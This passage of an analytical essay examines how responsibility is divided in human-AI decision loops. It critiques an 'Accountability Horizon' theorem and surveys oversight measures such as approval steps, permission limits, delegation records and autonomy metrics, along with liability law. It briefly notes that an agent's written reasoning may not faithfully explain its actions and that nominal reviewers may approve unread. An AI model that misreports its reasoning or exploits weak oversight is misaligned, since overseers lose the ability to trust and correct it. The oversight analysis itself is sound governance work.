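The horizon depends on how many members the smallest mixed cycle has, regardless of what they do. When Λ is 0.7, a trading loop of three members has a capacity of 0.9, which leaves 10% of the responsibility unassigned. If the firm routes the trader's instructions through a clerk who forwards nearly all of them unread, the loop has four members and a capacity of 1.2, which puts it below the horizon. The formula then allows the firm to assign the clerk up to 30% of the responsibility, even though the clerk may have almost no idea what the agents will do.

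A firm can also get below the horizon by installing a nearly passive machine, because Λ depends only on the least autonomous AI system in any mixed cycle. If the firm gives a compliance officer a spelling checker that adapts to the officer's corrections and has a compound autonomy of 0.01, the firm's Λ falls from 0.7 to 0.01. The trading loop has not changed, and by the proof's own reasoning its capacity is still only 0.9, but the test now places the firm far below the horizon.

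Calculating a separate limit for each participant easily repairs this defect. In the hospital, the physician and the treatment recommender both have to predict the diagnostic model, which limits them to 0.745 each. The diagnostic model has to predict the recommender, so its limit is 0.825. The total is 2.315 instead of the 2.475 that Tibebu and Shemtaga calculate. A spelling checker elsewhere in the building no longer affects these limits. The base rate is still missing, though, so these figures are no more reliable than the formula behind them.

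### People outside the loop

The proof requires an outcome that only the loop's members can affect, and Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that the combination of actions the loop settles on is always such an outcome. Their hospital example is a counterexample. The resource allocator is outside the mixed cycle but sends its output to the treatment recommender inside it. If the allocator reports that no scanner is free, the recommender may propose an antibiotic instead of a scan. The allocator then affects where the loop settles, and attributability does not exclude the allocator. In the trading firm, where 18 densely connected participants form 77 mixed cycles, few loops are likely to be isolated from everyone else.

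The hospital's managers and the model's developer do not appear in the graph. Tibebu and Shemtaga reason that an outsider's action leaves the members' equations unchanged. But the developer's decisions determined how the diagnostic model responds to an acceptance, and the managers decided to send it the acceptances. Suppose a loop has a capacity of 0.9, and the managers knew from testing that it settles on the wrong illness in 15% of cases like this one. If the managers count as contributors, the total rises to 1.05 and full allocation is possible.

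The axioms do not exclude earlier actions, though Tibebu and Shemtaga could object that the managers acted months earlier and took no part in this decision. But the driver with epilepsy is responsible for a crash because of an earlier choice. The unassigned 10% may exist only because the graph omits the people who built the loop.

Some of the participants in the graph are machines. If all three members of the hospital's loop had the maximum foresight of 0.825, Tibebu and Shemtaga's method of dividing responsibility in proportion to foresight would give each a third, so software would hold two-thirds of the responsibility in a hospital that they call governable. The physician's share could be larger, but never above 82.5%.

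### Tibebu and Shemtaga's defences

Tibebu and Shemtaga anticipate the objection that completeness is too strict a requirement. They reply that requiring the shares to add up only to a lower total, γ, raises the horizon but does not remove it. At a Λ of 0.9, only 30% of the responsibility could be assigned in a loop of three, so even a requirement to assign half could not be met. Their reply is correct if one accepts the limit on foresight.

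Their reasons for insisting on a γ of 1 are less convincing. They point out that courts can hold each defendant fully liable for a harm that cannot be divided. But if two defendants are each liable for all of it, their liabilities add up to 200%, even though the victim can collect only once. That rule helps victims get full compensation because it does not limit each defendant to a share. They also say that proving the impossibility at 1 gives the strongest constraint, but showing that a system cannot assign even 90% of the responsibility is a stronger result than showing that it cannot assign all of it.

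Tibebu and Shemtaga also defend the theorem for groups that pool their knowledge. They consider replacing the individual limits with one for the group, equal to its best-informed member's foresight plus whatever the members gain by pooling, and claim that the impossibility survives with a higher threshold. But there is a counterexample in which a trader and two agents each privately receive a random yes or no, and the loop ends in a sale if the number of yeses is odd. Each alone can give a sale a probability of only 0.5, but they can predict it perfectly by pooling their answers. The group's limit is therefore 1, and full allocation is possible however autonomous the agents are.

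The threshold could also be lower instead of higher. If three members each have a foresight of 0.3 and gain nothing by pooling, the group's limit is 0.3, while their individual limits add up to 0.9. Tibebu and Shemtaga defend their claim with the interaction residual, the sum of effects that travel round the loop, but the main proof does not use it.

They also defend the assumption that each AI system mixes a human-aligned policy with an autonomous one. They say the theorem still applies to a system whose behaviour differs from such a mixture by at most δ, provided the system exceeds the horizon by more than δ. For a loop of three and a δ of 0.05, Λ would have to be above about 0.717. This is a reasonable response to the complaint that real systems do not divide neatly into two policies.

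For systems that are nothing like a mixture, the paper proposes a measure that could be estimated from logs of inputs and outputs. It is based on how much the supervisor's beliefs improve a prediction of the system's action once the system's own state is known. If a system has received an instruction and always follows it, anyone who knows its state also knows the instruction, so the supervisor's beliefs add nothing. The formula therefore rates the most obedient system as completely autonomous. Even a corrected measure would limit only information, and the argument would still need a valid step from information to probability.

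Their largest concession is that the impossibility disappears if responsibility can belong to the group. They suggest that a future theory of group responsibility could use the Shapley value.

### Other ways to measure blame

Published alternatives already avoid some of these problems. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, measure how much an action raised the probability of a harm compared with something else the person could have done. They then reduce the result if the alternative would have been costly:

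blameworthiness = rise in probability × (N − extra cost) / N

The larger N is, the less the cost reduces blameworthiness. In the invented hospital figures, accepting the antibiotic led to a 70% risk of death, while checking the scan would have reduced the risk to 22%, a difference of 0.48. If checking had an extra cost of 10 and N were 40, the physician's blameworthiness would be 0.48 × (1 − 10/40), or 0.36. If the only alternative had been for the physician to give up their own life, the cost could reduce blameworthiness almost to zero.

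The probabilities need not be the ones the person believed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warning about patients with heart conditions. They would use the probability the doctor should have had. Tibebu and Shemtaga's bound uses what the participant actually knew, so a doctor who does not read warnings has a lower limit than one who does.

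The speeding driver's blameworthiness is still tiny on this measure, at 0.009 if driving carefully would have reduced the risk from 1% to 0.1%. But Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not require the figures to add up to one, so there is no missing 99% to assign to anyone. They also treat intention as a separate part of moral responsibility. Roughly, a person intends an outcome if they would not have acted had the action been unable to affect it. The sniper intends the death in this sense, however unlikely the shot was to succeed.

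Their measure can assign too little blame when a group causes harm. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen who share a lake where all the fish will die if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects ten others to overfish anyway, and all 100 do. If each is 99.9% sure that the fish will die whatever he does, his own choice can raise the probability by at most 0.001. The blame for all 100 then adds up to at most 0.1, although together they killed the fish. The foreseeability bound gives a more sensible answer here, because each fisherman could predict the outcome almost perfectly and so can bear 1% of the responsibility.

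Friedenberg and Halpern's solution is to blame the group first. They compare what happened with what the members could have achieved by coordinating, and reduce the group's blame if coordination would have been costly. Suppose the fishermen could have cut the risk from nearly 100% to 10% by installing sensors, and the cost reduces their blame by a third. The group's blameworthiness is 0.9 × 2/3, or 0.6. The Shapley value then divides it among the members, so each gets 0.006 if they are all alike. If the fishermen had no common language and could not have coordinated, the group's blame and each member's share would be close to zero.

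On this approach, the members' shares add up to the group's blame, however much that is. The other 0.4 reflects how difficult the harm was to prevent, and nobody has to bear it. For a trading loop, one would ask what adding a pause before large trades would have cost the firm and its staff. Neither paper's method applies directly to loops, because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner exclude causal models in which variables affect each other in a circle, and Friedenberg and Halpern let each participant act only once.

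Some philosophers reject the idea of a fixed total. Michael Zimmerman argued in 1985 that a person's responsibility does not shrink because more people are involved. If two gunmen fire at the same moment and either bullet would have killed the victim, each is as responsible as if he had fired alone. Completeness makes more sense for compensation, because the payments should normally add up to the victim's loss.

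### Published reception

A 2026 paper by Blanchette, posted on the research repository Zenodo, appears to be the only published response so far. Blanchette reports deriving the same result independently and accepts it as a proven impossibility. The paper applies it to legal proceedings over criminal risk assessment, algorithmic discrimination and medical decisions made with AI. Blanchette argues that courts in all three areas have had to reach decisions even though the admissible evidence did not establish what caused the AI system's output. Blanchette proposes designing systems that withhold authority for a decision from everyone if nobody could trace its causes.

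Tibebu and Shemtaga assume that the full causal model is known, and derive the shortfall from what participants could not predict beforehand. Courts have a different problem when evidence is lacking, because they may be unable to establish what caused a decision even if everyone involved could easily have predicted it. Better records might solve that problem, but records made after the decision cannot change what the participants were able to foresee.

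Tibebu and Shemtaga call their theorem the first impossibility result in AI governance. Whether it is the first depends on what counts as governance, because Triantafyllou and colleagues proved in 2021 that no method of dividing blame among a team of decision-makers can satisfy efficiency, symmetry, invariance and performance monotonicity together. The 2021 proof makes no assumption about how autonomous the decision-makers are.

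## Changing the interaction graph and limiting autonomy

An organisation can change who influences whom in a decision, what each participant knows, and what its AI systems may do without permission. The Accountability Horizon is a poor test of whether such a change has worked, because it leaves out how often an outcome happens anyway and counts participants who know almost nothing. The interaction graph behind it is still a useful starting point, because drawing one makes people write down who influences the decision.

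### Drawing the graph

The first step is to list every person and AI system that can affect the decision, which is hard if different departments have set up their own agents. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends a central register in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The register ties each agent to a person, a department or a supervising agent.

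The next step is to draw an arrow wherever one participant's output influences another. IMDA recommends a security method called taint tracing, which maps a system's workflows to find where untrusted data could travel. The same map would reveal arrows that people had forgotten to draw.

Shared databases hide many of these arrows. Suppose the hospital stops sending the physician's responses to the diagnostic model, but the physician's acceptance still goes into the patient's record. If the model reads the record before it ranks the illnesses again, the physician still influences it. Tibebu and Shemtaga say their causal model can represent shared databases as hidden variables. The simplest way to show this influence on the graph is to draw an arrow from each person or AI system that writes an entry to each one that reads it before the decision is final. Giving the database its own node would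 turn a loop of three into a loop of four and raise the horizon from 0.667 to 0.75, even though a database cannot take any responsibility.

The graph also depends on where a decision starts and ends. A trader who instructs an agent and then approves its trade forms a two-party loop with the agent. If the firm treats the instruction as a separate, earlier decision, the loop disappears from the graph, even though the trader and the agent still interact in the same way. The firm should therefore define where each decision starts and ends before it looks for loops.

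### Finding the smallest mixed cycle

Mixed cycles are quick to detect, because a graph has one exactly when one of its strongly connected components contains both a human and an AI system. A strongly connected component is a group of participants that can all reach one another by following the arrows, and to which no other participant can be added.

The members of a mixed cycle can all reach one another, so they belong to the same component. Conversely, if a component contains both a human and an AI system, any route from the human to the AI system must include an arrow from some human to some AI system. Both ends of that arrow are in the component, so the AI system at one end can reach the human at the other, and the shortest route back completes a mixed cycle.

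We can use the same reasoning to find the smallest mixed cycle. For each arrow from a human to a machine, we find the shortest path from the machine back to the human and add one to the number of arrows on that path. The lowest result is the size of the cycle. In the hospital, the only such arrow runs from the physician to the diagnostic model. The path back passes through the treatment recommender and has two arrows, so the cycle has three participants.

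Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest Johnson's algorithm, which lists every cycle in the graph. That is manageable for their trading firm, which has 77 mixed cycles, but if all 18 participants influenced one another, there would be about a quadrillion cycles. The shortest-path method would need at most 80 searches, one for each pairing of a person with an agent.

### Stopping the AI from reacting to its reviewer

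Tibebu and Shemtaga recommend that AI systems not adapt to their reviewers' responses within the same decision. The physician's acceptance would then no longer count as evidence for pneumonia in the hospital's diagnostic model, so it could not reinforce the model's first mistake.

The physician must still be able to refuse the drug. The hospital can cancel the prescription when this happens without sending the refusal to the diagnostic model. Similarly, a trader's veto can go to the software that sends orders to the exchange. If the veto goes to the trading agent instead, and the agent responds with a different trade, the trader and the agent are in a loop again.

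The main drawback is that the model cannot learn from what the physician notices, such as a swollen leg, which is a common sign of a clot. The hospital could let physicians enter such observations while withholding their acceptances and refusals from the model. The graph would still contain a loop, but a less dangerous one, because an observation adds new information about the patient, whereas an acceptance may only repeat what the model proposed.

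Removing one arrow is also not enough in a densely connected system. The trading firm would have to remove every arrow from a person to an agent in the same component. Some influence cannot be removed. For example, the physician's choice of drug changes the patient's symptoms, which the model needs as input.

Feedback can continue between decisions. X0PA, a recruitment software company that IMDA describes, lets recruiters override its agents' recommendations and can use their feedback to refine the system. If the system stays fixed while a company fills a post, the feedback creates no mixed cycle for that decision. Over several months, though, the system could learn the recruiters' prejudices.

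### Choosing who decides last

When participants act at the same time, each may be unable to guarantee a good outcome. Taking turns can solve this, as it did for the dance team, if the last person to act knows what the others have done and can still change the result. This slows the work, because people and AI systems that could have worked in parallel must wait for each other. Taking turns fails when two participants each have a veto, as in the clemency procedure. The organisation then has to take one of the vetoes away.

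Giving one person the final choice between the possible outcomes removes the void, but that person may not be the one who deserves blame. Jiang and Naumov describe how Naumov's uncle, trying to obey the law, braked at a yellow light and was badly hurt when a lorry hit his car from behind. In their model, the lorry driver could not have avoided the collision by braking, but the uncle could have avoided it by driving on. The uncle alone is therefore responsible under the could-have-prevented rule.

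Giving a person the final choice is more useful if that person understands what could go wrong. IMDA recommends that reviewers have enough expertise to judge an agent's work, but people who use AI to write software often lack it. X0PA trains recruiters to expect its agents to misread unusual careers. Review by experts takes up their time, and it can make decisions worse if the AI system is more accurate than the expert.

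IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers override the agent and how long they take, to find out whether they are really checking. Neither figure distinguishes careless approval from justified agreement, so an organisation would also have to recheck some approved cases.

A reviewer should not also have to answer for every other part of the system. At the professional services firm PwC Singapore, each party answers for something it can find out about and change. Employees check reports that AI agents have drafted, someone else is accountable for whether the AI system suits the task, and the development team has to watch for changes in the underlying model.

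### Narrowing permissions

IMDA distinguishes what an agent's tools and permissions allow it to do (its action-space) from how freely it can decide what to do with them (its autonomy). An agent that can only read files may be completely free to choose which to read, while one that can delete them may have to follow a fixed procedure.

Tibebu and Shemtaga say that reducing the action-space lowers executive autonomy, the probability that an agent does something its supervisor would not approve. This is true only if the agent loses actions that the supervisor would have rejected. Removing a tool that the agent always used well could raise that probability, because the supervisor would reject a larger share of the agent's remaining actions.

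The trading firm shows how the calculation works. After its agents became more autonomous, the lowest compound autonomy in the loop, Λ, was 0.700. With three participants, the loop's capacity was 0.900, which left 10% of the responsibility unassigned. As an illustration, suppose this Λ belongs to an agent with an executive autonomy of 0.94 and an epistemic autonomy of 0.745. The firm blocks a type of trade that makes up 5% of the agent's actions and that its supervisor would never approve, and the agent makes acceptable trades instead. Its executive autonomy falls to 0.89:

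Λ = 0.89 × 0.745 = 0.663

capacity = 3 × (1 − 0.663) = 1.011

According to the formula, the firm can now assign all responsibility. Yet the supervisor would still reject 89% of what the agent does, and the other agent in the loop may not have changed. The improvement is also within the margin of error. Tibebu and Shemtaga recommend a safety margin of twice the possible error in the autonomy scores. If each score could be wrong by 0.01, Λ would have to fall below 0.647, and executive autonomy below about 0.87.

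Blocking the trades is still worthwhile. IMDA prefers to make an action impossible through access controls rather than instruct an agent not to take it. It recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, for a limited time, and never permissions that the person granting them lacks. These limits work even when nobody is monitoring the agent. They give power mainly to the managers who set them, so those managers should answer for what they allowed.

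### Requiring approval

An organisation can also let an agent propose an action but not carry it out without approval. IMDA describes four levels of human involvement:

- A human reviews and approves every action.
- The agent needs approval for significant steps, such as changing a database, and the human can take over at any time.
- The agent needs approval only at critical steps or when something fails.
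- The agent needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions later.

IMDA recommends requiring approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and refusing permission automatically if no reviewer can be reached. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, can read files freely but by default must ask before changing them. If a suspicious command resembles one the user has already approved, CodeBuddy can ask again.

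Requests for approval take time and interrupt people, who may start approving them without reading them. If an agent waits for a reply and adapts its next step to it, the agent and the reviewer also form a mixed cycle of two, for which the horizon is only 0.5. Removing approvals because of the formula would usually be a mistake, since a reviewer who understands the request can prevent harm that nobody else would have stopped.

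### Sharing the AI's evidence

The trading firm could instead show the trader more of the agent's evidence. If this lowered the agent's epistemic autonomy from 0.745 to 0.70, Λ would fall to 0.658 and the capacity would rise to 1.026. Unlike blocking a type of trade, this would also help the trader understand the agent better.

But epistemic autonomy can also fall because the agent loses information that the supervisor never had, since it measures the share of uncertainty in the agent's beliefs that the supervisor's beliefs don't explain. A firm could improve its score without teaching its traders anything, by cutting off its agents' private market data or training the agents to agree with the traders. Either change would also remove much of the reason for using the agents.

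Sharing evidence takes up the reviewer's time and may expose confidential data. IMDA advises short approval requests that state the risk clearly, instead of long logs. CodeBuddy, for example, explains in plain language that a complicated command will back up a database without changing it.

IMDA warns that an agent's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did. Solozobov argues that the agent's account should be backed by verifiable evidence, such as proof that the software checked a spending limit before allowing a payment.

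### Limiting delegation between AI agents

An AI agent can divide a task among other agents, which may divide it again. If each agent delegates to three others, one layer of delegation involves four agents and three layers involve 40. Each agent may keep its own records, and there may be no single record of the whole decision.

Solozobov proposes recording every handover. Each record would include the task, its limits, what the receiving agent was authorised to do, any further delegation, the result, and identifiers linking it to the previous record. Solozobov expects responsibility to become harder to trace as the chain of handovers gets longer and branches more, and impossible to trace without such records. The second claim is too strong, since language models have often identified the agent at fault from ordinary logs. The argument is analytical and has not been tested on real systems.

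Even good records may stop where another company's system begins, because a customer usually cannot find out how a vendor's model reached a result. Vendors may also not have fully tested what their agents do in other companies' systems, so the pharmaceutical company MSD by default restricts agents built into a vendor's software to that software. This restriction contains the agents' mistakes but also prevents the agents from completing tasks that involve several systems.

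Permissions are also difficult to manage because, as IMDA notes, existing login systems typically assume a single user and don't work well for agents that act for several people or create further agents. IMDA recommends that agents not be able to transfer their permissions to other agents.

Several agents with narrow roles can be safer than one with unrestricted access, and IMDA recommends this approach in its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. An organisation can follow this advice and still keep delegation shallow by having one coordinating agent assign tasks to specialised agents that cannot delegate further. It should also limit the memory the agents share, because shared memory could add new arrows between them in the interaction graph.

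Fixed rules can replace some of the agents' decisions. A system that combines rules with a machine-learning model automatically supplies three of the six parts of Solozobov's decision record. A model with a human reviewer supplies only one, and a system of AI agents supplies none. These are Solozobov's own ratings, but a plausible reason for them is that a rule leaves a record of which threshold a case crossed, while a reviewer may leave only a click. However, rules cannot handle cases their authors did not anticipate.

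### Slowing decisions to the pace of review

The trading firm could hold back any trades that its traders have no time to check. This could be expensive, because prices change while the trades wait. Holding trades back also helps only if the traders keep the time they gain. If the firm halves the number of trades but then gives each trader twice as many agents to supervise, nobody understands any more than before.

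Slowing only the most important decisions is less of a burden than slowing all of them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions that AI agents took using Anthropic's models. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People could review those roughly 8,000 actions much more easily than the full set. But a reversible action can still do harm before anyone reverses it. By the time the hospital stops giving the wrong antibiotic, the patient has already spent days without treatment for the clot.

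### Which changes help the trading firm

The table compares several changes, using Tibebu and Shemtaga's formula. A capacity below 1 means that some responsibility must go unassigned.

| Change | Λ | Capacity | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.700 | 0.900 | None |
| Block some unwelcome trades | 0.663 | 1.011 | The agent can no longer make those trades |
| Show the trader more evidence | 0.658 | 1.026 | The trader can foresee more, given time to read it |
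| Add a reviewer who forwards everything unread | 0.700 | 1.200 | Almost none |
| Remove all arrows from people to agents | Theorem does not apply | No limit from the theorem | The agents no longer adapt to people's responses |

Like the clerk who forwarded the trader's instructions, the nominal reviewer raises the capacity more than blocking trades or sharing evidence does, but gains no knowledge or real power. The reviewer could easily become a moral crumple zone.

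Removing the arrows makes the process easier to investigate, but the trader knows no more about the agents than before. If the trader's instructions were the only way to stop a trade, removing them would also take away the trader's power to stop it. The firm would do better to combine the change with a veto over the trade itself, a clear display of the agent's evidence and enough time to use both. The trader could then both understand a bad trade and stop it, which no single number in the table measures.

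### Measuring autonomy in deployed agents

Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest estimating executive autonomy from approval records, and epistemic autonomy by comparing people's predictions with the AI system's. Both methods work only if people pay attention. If a trader approves everything without reading it, the agent will appear never to do anything its supervisor would reject. A firm would get a better estimate by having experts carefully review a random sample of actions.

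Another method is to inspect the code that runs the agent. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, by Stein, Cihon and colleagues, scores this code on how much impact the agent can have and how much oversight it receives, and demonstrates the method on AutoGen, a framework for building AI agents. Inspecting code avoids the risk of running a dangerous agent in a test. It can show that a program asks for a person's approval, but not whether that person will read the request before approving it.

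Anthropic measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works in practice during each turn, from when it starts working until it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

People also supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. New users let it act without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary. That is reasonable, although interrupting the agent does not prove that a user noticed every serious problem.

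Humans appeared to be involved in some way in about 73% of actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. The figure was 87% for the simplest tasks but 67% for complex ones, where mistakes are probably harder to foresee. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

These figures cover only one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and Claude itself classified the actions. Anthropic could not always see whether a person checked the result later. The figures also do not measure compound autonomy, since an agent can work for 45 minutes entirely within its instructions or do something unauthorised in its first second.

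### What organisations lose by limiting autonomy

IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously oversee every agent at scale. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, IMDA's framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Organisations must therefore decide for themselves how much autonomy is worth the risk.

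Some of the companies in IMDA's case studies report large benefits from automation. At a financial institution in Hong Kong, an agentic system built by Cyber Sierra cut the time needed to answer a security questionnaire from more than 100 hours of work to 15 minutes. If someone had to check every answer properly, much of that saving could disappear.

Dayos, a company that automates office work, limits autonomy only where mistakes would be serious or hard to undo. Its agent handles about 60% of internal IT requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a solution that an engineer must approve. People handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Even with these limits, Dayos saved $121,000 a year in licensing costs by replacing its old ticketing system.

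Anthropic also reports that Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Better models could explain both changes, because people have less reason to intervene when an agent makes fewer mistakes. The figures therefore do not prove that the interventions had been lowering the agent's success rate.

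None of these examples isolates the effect of limiting autonomy, because the technology or the work changed as well. An organisation could measure that effect by giving the same agent similar tasks with and without an approval step, then comparing how long the tasks took, how many errors got through and how much harm those errors did.

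## Legal rules that name someone responsible

Even a well-designed decision system will sometimes injure people, who then need to know whom to sue. Courts and legislatures faced this problem long before AI, because factories, vehicles and medicines also cause injuries for which fault is hard to prove. Most of their solutions relax one of the three requirements behind Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem: attributability, the foreseeability bound or completeness.

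Suppose a patient at the hospital survives a blood clot but can never work again, and a court values the injury at 100. The three possible defendants are the developer of the diagnostic model, the hospital and the physician. The model was defective because it missed far more clots than the public had a right to expect. The developer had tested it as thoroughly as a court would require, although a more expensive test would have revealed the problem. The hospital chose and monitored the model carefully. The physician, a hospital employee, had plenty of time to open a scan that showed the clot but did not.

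### Negligence

People are liable in negligence if their failure to take reasonable care causes a foreseeable kind of harm. *AB 316* (2025), the California Legislature's analysis of a bill on AI, describes this in California law as harm through "want of ordinary care or skill". In the invented case, only the physician was careless, so the physician owes the patient 100. If the physician had opened the scan and made a reasonable mistake in reading it, nobody would owe anything and the patient would bear the whole loss.

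Negligence therefore does not satisfy completeness. It also protects defendants less than the foreseeability bound does, because the careless physician owes the full 100 even if only one such scan in a hundred shows a clot.

Since 1 January 2026, people sued in California over harm from an AI system they developed, modified or used may not argue in their defence that it "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). Assemblywoman Maggy Krell called the law "a simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's statement, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), and the law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as "narrow but targeted".

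The ban on pleading that a model acted autonomously is narrow. Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The developer in the invented case can therefore still plead that a reasonable developer would not have foreseen the missed clots. This lack of foreseeability was central to Matthias's argument, and the ban does not address it, so the developer still owes nothing in negligence.

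In 2025, US senators introduced two bills that would change AI developers' liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act would let people sue developers of defective AI systems under a federal product liability law. The RISE Act would shield developers from many lawsuits over tools used by professionals such as physicians, provided the developers disclose how the tools work and where they fail. This shield would make physicians more likely to have to pay damages themselves.

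### Product liability

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays if its product was defective and the defect caused the injury, however careful the manufacturer was. The developer therefore owes 100 whether or not the physician was careless. This relaxes the foreseeability bound, because a manufacturer can owe the full amount for a harm it had no particular reason to expect.

The EU has had strict product liability since 1985, but the old rules left it unclear whether software was a product. Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software is a product even if customers only access it online, and AI developers count as manufacturers. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* confirms that the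 new rules cover products that go on the market after that date. The 1985 rules continue to cover older ones. An older AI system that changes substantially through continuous learning counts as newly released when the change happens, so it would probably come under the new rules.

The directive directly addresses part of Matthias's argument. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes. The manufacturer has a defence if even the most advanced scientific knowledge could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove this defence for some kinds of product. The defence fails in the invented case because the more expensive test would have revealed the problem. The defence depends on the knowledge available while the manufacturer still controls the product, and a developer that can send out updates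 still has control. Developers therefore have a reason to keep testing after release.

A warning that the model sometimes misses clots would not make a defective model safe. Manufacturers must also allow for predictable misuse, including lapses in concentration, so the developer should expect some physicians not to open the scan.

Normally the patient has to prove the defect, the injury and the causal link between them. The directive eases this burden in three ways:

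- A court must presume a defect if the defendant withholds relevant evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules or if it obviously malfunctioned.
- Once the defect is established, the court must presume the causal link if the injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient has to show only that the defect or the causal link is likely. The patient does not have to explain how the AI system works.

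Defendants may rebut any of these presumptions. In practice, the presumptions also relax attributability, because a developer that cannot rebut them may have to pay for an injury its model did not cause.

The hospital might also count as a manufacturer. A business that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it into service, takes on a manufacturer's liability. If the hospital fed its physicians' acceptances back into the model, and the developer had never considered that a hospital might do this, the hospital may have changed how the product works and made it more dangerous. A court could then hold the hospital liable without finding it careless.

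The directive also ensures that the patient can usually find someone in the supply chain to sue. If the developer is outside the EU, the patient can sue the importer or the developer's authorised representative, or, if there is neither, a company that handled storage and delivery. If the patient cannot identify any of them, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one of them, or its own supplier, within a month.

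Strict liability still does not cover every harm. A model that misses very few clots may not be defective, even though it missed this patient's, and then the developer owes nothing. The directive also covers only death, injury, property damage and loss of data, and only private individuals can claim. It does not cover purely financial losses or discrimination, so neither the claimant whose welfare payment stopped because of two faulty flags nor the trading firm's client who lost their savings could use it.

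Such people have to rely on other laws, often ones that require fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made causation easier to prove in fault-based claims. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

### Answering for someone else

Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that its employees commit at work. The hospital therefore owes the patient 100 for the physician's carelessness, even though it took every precaution. This relaxes attributability, since the hospital need not have contributed to the mistake. The usual justifications are that the employer profits from the work, decides how employees do it and can insure against their mistakes.

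All three reasons apply equally well to a hospital that uses an AI system, but the rule does not, because it requires an employee who committed a wrong and an AI system is not an employee. If a junior doctor carelessly overlooks a clot, the patient can sue the hospital. If the hospital replaces the junior doctor with a model that overlooks the same clot, the patient loses this claim and must show that the model was defective or that somebody was careless in using it. Some lawyers would extend vicarious liability to AI systems to close this gap. Courts would then need a standard for judging a machine's mistakes, perhaps whether a competent junior doctor would have made them.

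Several parties can also owe damages for the same injury. In the invented case, the physician is liable for negligence, the hospital as the employer, and the developer as the manufacturer. Under joint and several liability, the patient may collect the full 100 from any of them, but no more than 100 in total. The one who pays can then ask the others to contribute.

Joint liability matters most when a defendant cannot pay. Suppose a court would eventually assign 60% of the damages to the developer and 40% to the hospital, which is liable for its physician. If the developer is bankrupt, the hospital has to pay the full amount. If each defendant owed only its own share, the patient would receive 40%. Joint liability therefore achieves completeness by giving up the foreseeability bound.

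When several companies in the supply chain are liable for the same damage, the directive makes them jointly and severally liable, so the patient can claim the full amount from any of them and the companies settle their shares afterwards. A manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes the patient even if someone else, such as an inattentive physician, helped cause the injury. A small software company may agree with a larger manufacturer that the larger one will not ask it to contribute, but no contract can limit what the patient can claim.

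### Insurance and compensation funds

A legislature can also arrange for payment without waiting for a court to find anyone liable. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, insurers compensate people hurt in accidents that automated vehicles cause, as the law firm Shoosmiths explains in *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability*. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else at fault.

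A compensation fund goes further and abandons attributability, because every hospital that uses the model pays into it, including those whose patients are never hurt. If one patient in 10,000 suffers an injury that warrants 100 in compensation, a levy of 0.01 on each use of the model pays for all the injuries. The United States has paid for vaccine injuries in this way since the late 1980s, with a tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose protects against. Congress created the programme after lawsuits had led several manufacturers to stop making vaccines.

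The EU directive permits member states to set up funds to compensate people who cannot recover damages because nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent. It favors private over public money for these funds. Since it does not require member states to set one up, some victims may still receive nothing.

The table shows who pays for the invented injury, with the first three rules each applied alone.

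| Rule | Physician careless | Everyone careful | Requirement relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Physician pays 100 | Patient bears the loss | Completeness |
| Product liability | Developer pays 100 | Developer pays 100 | Foreseeability bound |
| Vicarious liability | Hospital pays 100 | Patient bears the loss | Attributability |
| Joint and several liability | Patient can collect 100 from any of the three | Developer pays 100 | Foreseeability bound |
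| Compensation fund | Fund pays 100 | Fund pays 100 | Attributability |

### Safer systems or fewer systems

The main economic argument for strict liability is that it makes companies take precautions that courts would not think to require. Suppose the more expensive test costs the developer 3 and would prevent injuries worth 5 on average. A court judging negligence may not know that the test is possible, in which case the developer can skip it without being held liable. Under strict liability, the developer pays for every injury, so it gains by running the test whether or not a court knows about it.

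The historical evidence for this argument is mixed. In the early twentieth century, American states replaced negligence with no-fault compensation for workplace injuries. The economist James Chelius found in 1976 that deaths from machinery had fallen as a result. Price Fishback found in 1987 that deaths in coal mines had risen, and suggested that mine owners could not easily supervise miners who worked far apart underground. Strict liability seems to work best when the party that pays can prevent the injury. AI developers are better placed than the mine owners were, because they can test a model centrally and correct every copy of it, but they have little influence over how many cases a hospital gives each physician.

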